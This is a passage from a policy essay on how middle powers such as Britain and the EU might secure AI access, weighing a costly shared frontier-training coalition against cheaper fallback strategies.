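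Leicht calls the $500 billion estimate a rough guess. It includes $275 billion to $300 billion for about three million advanced chips and the secure data centers to house them, which would together draw five to six gigawatts. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, this would come to $190 billion to $228 billion, but Leicht allows extra for inexperienced builders and a crowded market. Another $25 billion would buy about half of the AI companies in the member countries, such as Mistral and Cohere, for their staff and technology. Governments would carry most of the early risk and own the company in return, as with Airbus. Abecassis and colleagues also take Airbus as a precedent for their plan. Leicht would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join while they depend on the United States for their security.

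The United States could obstruct the project with tariffs or by withholding intelligence. Leicht told Reed that it could also act more directly, because the project would need American chips and, at least at first, the American coding agents that do much of the work in frontier laboratories. Dependence on the agents looks like a smaller weakness now than it did in June, since the best open-weight model is about three months behind. Dependence on the chips remains a serious weakness, because a government that restricted Fable over its dangerous hacking skills is unlikely to approve three million chips for a foreign copy that it could not control.

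A smaller capacity to train models might still be useful. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues for national models that do not compete at the frontier and serve as an "always-on fallback", while access to American models remains the priority. Today such a model would add little to what an ally could run after a cutoff, because Kimi is free to download and better than most national models. The reason to build one is to keep a team that has trained a large model, in case China stops publishing weights or Washington restricts them. Leicht accepts one shared fallback developer for European allies on similar grounds, but warns that governments tend to protect a national champion by making ministries and companies use its weaker products.

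Britain will soon test how well this works. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a group of British firms is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, for release in late 2026. Isambard draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

### What Britain is buying

In July 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of a House of Commons committee that had examined British science and diplomacy, warned that Britain needed a realistic plan for sovereign capabilities in critical areas, or risked losing access "at the whim of its partners", according to Computer Weekly. The government had announced a £1.1 billion plan on June 8, four days before the American order. Its official name, the AI Hardware Plan, describes it better than "sovereignty plan", the name the press often uses.

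Under the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, a national AI supercomputer due in 2030 gets £750 million, of which £400 million is for chips. Another £120 million goes to British companies to develop new chips, and £45 million goes to training engineers. The state-owned British Business Bank will put up to £150 million into a fund for hardware companies. At Woodward and Rogoyski's prices for a 2026 cluster, £400 million would buy the equivalent of roughly 11,000 to 18,000 advanced chips. Those chips could run 50,000 agents on the more optimistic assumption about speed, but they are far too few to train a frontier model.

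The plan gives Britain somewhere to run a fallback, though the largest part won't be ready until 2030. It doesn't secure access to American models. Alwin Magimay of the British consultancy PA Consulting said in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* that a country in this position may have "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty". The chips the government orders for research may also be in use when a cutoff comes. At little extra cost, the government could reserve the right to take over a few thousand of them in an emergency, and practice doing so.

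Many other countries have bought something similar. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% have a foreign partner, usually an American one. According to the index, a national data center mostly moves a country's dependence from American cloud companies to other American suppliers. That seems too pessimistic about a cutoff, since a government can keep using chips it already owns, but the country would still need those suppliers to expand its computing capacity.

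### Where the strategies disagree

The United States Studies Centre wants trusted allies such as Australia to negotiate priority access. Leicht and Ball's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) says that middle powers can compete, and even lead, at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* rejects full self-sufficiency as too expensive and too slow, and defines sovereignty as the ability to act with agency and choice. These positions make sense if countries can usually get access to American AI and their main risk is failing to use it.

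Others put less weight on the American relationship. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) accepts that the frontier models and most of the computing power are in the United States, but says a strategy based only on closeness to Washington "looks less sensible with every passing day". It recommends that Britain's Sovereign AI Fund back open-source developers in Britain, Europe and the Commonwealth to build shared capability. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) rules out matching the United States or China across the whole industry, but warns middle powers against cutting off valuable partnerships.

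Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries negotiate guarantees of access, run open-weight models on domestic computers, pool capacity with neighbors, train more specialists and keep up basic cybersecurity. They also advise critical organizations to use at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, and to practice switching to a fallback stored at home. For a country that starts with little, they estimate that domestic inference would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a tuned national model less than $10 million, and independent testing tens of millions a year. The total over four years would be around a thousandth of the cost of Leicht's project.

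The United States follows some of this advice itself. In a memorandum on June 5, a week before the order against Anthropic, the president told American national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. An ally that asks for the same can fairly cite American policy as a precedent.

The layered strategy protects an ally well if good open-weight models keep appearing and a gap of a few months does limited harm. Leicht's argument for frontier training assumes instead that the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and that the United States has become too volatile to rely on. Every cheaper strategy depends on at least one of those assumptions being false. Leicht still prefers deals for access, partly because no government seems ready to pay its share of $500 billion.

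That leaves a government waiting for proof while the price rises. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on the subject but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing, since hardly any government will meet its conditions. A coalition could start with data centers, power connections and a few hundred experienced researchers. These would be useful even to a country that kept importing its models, and they take the longest to assemble if it later has to train its own.
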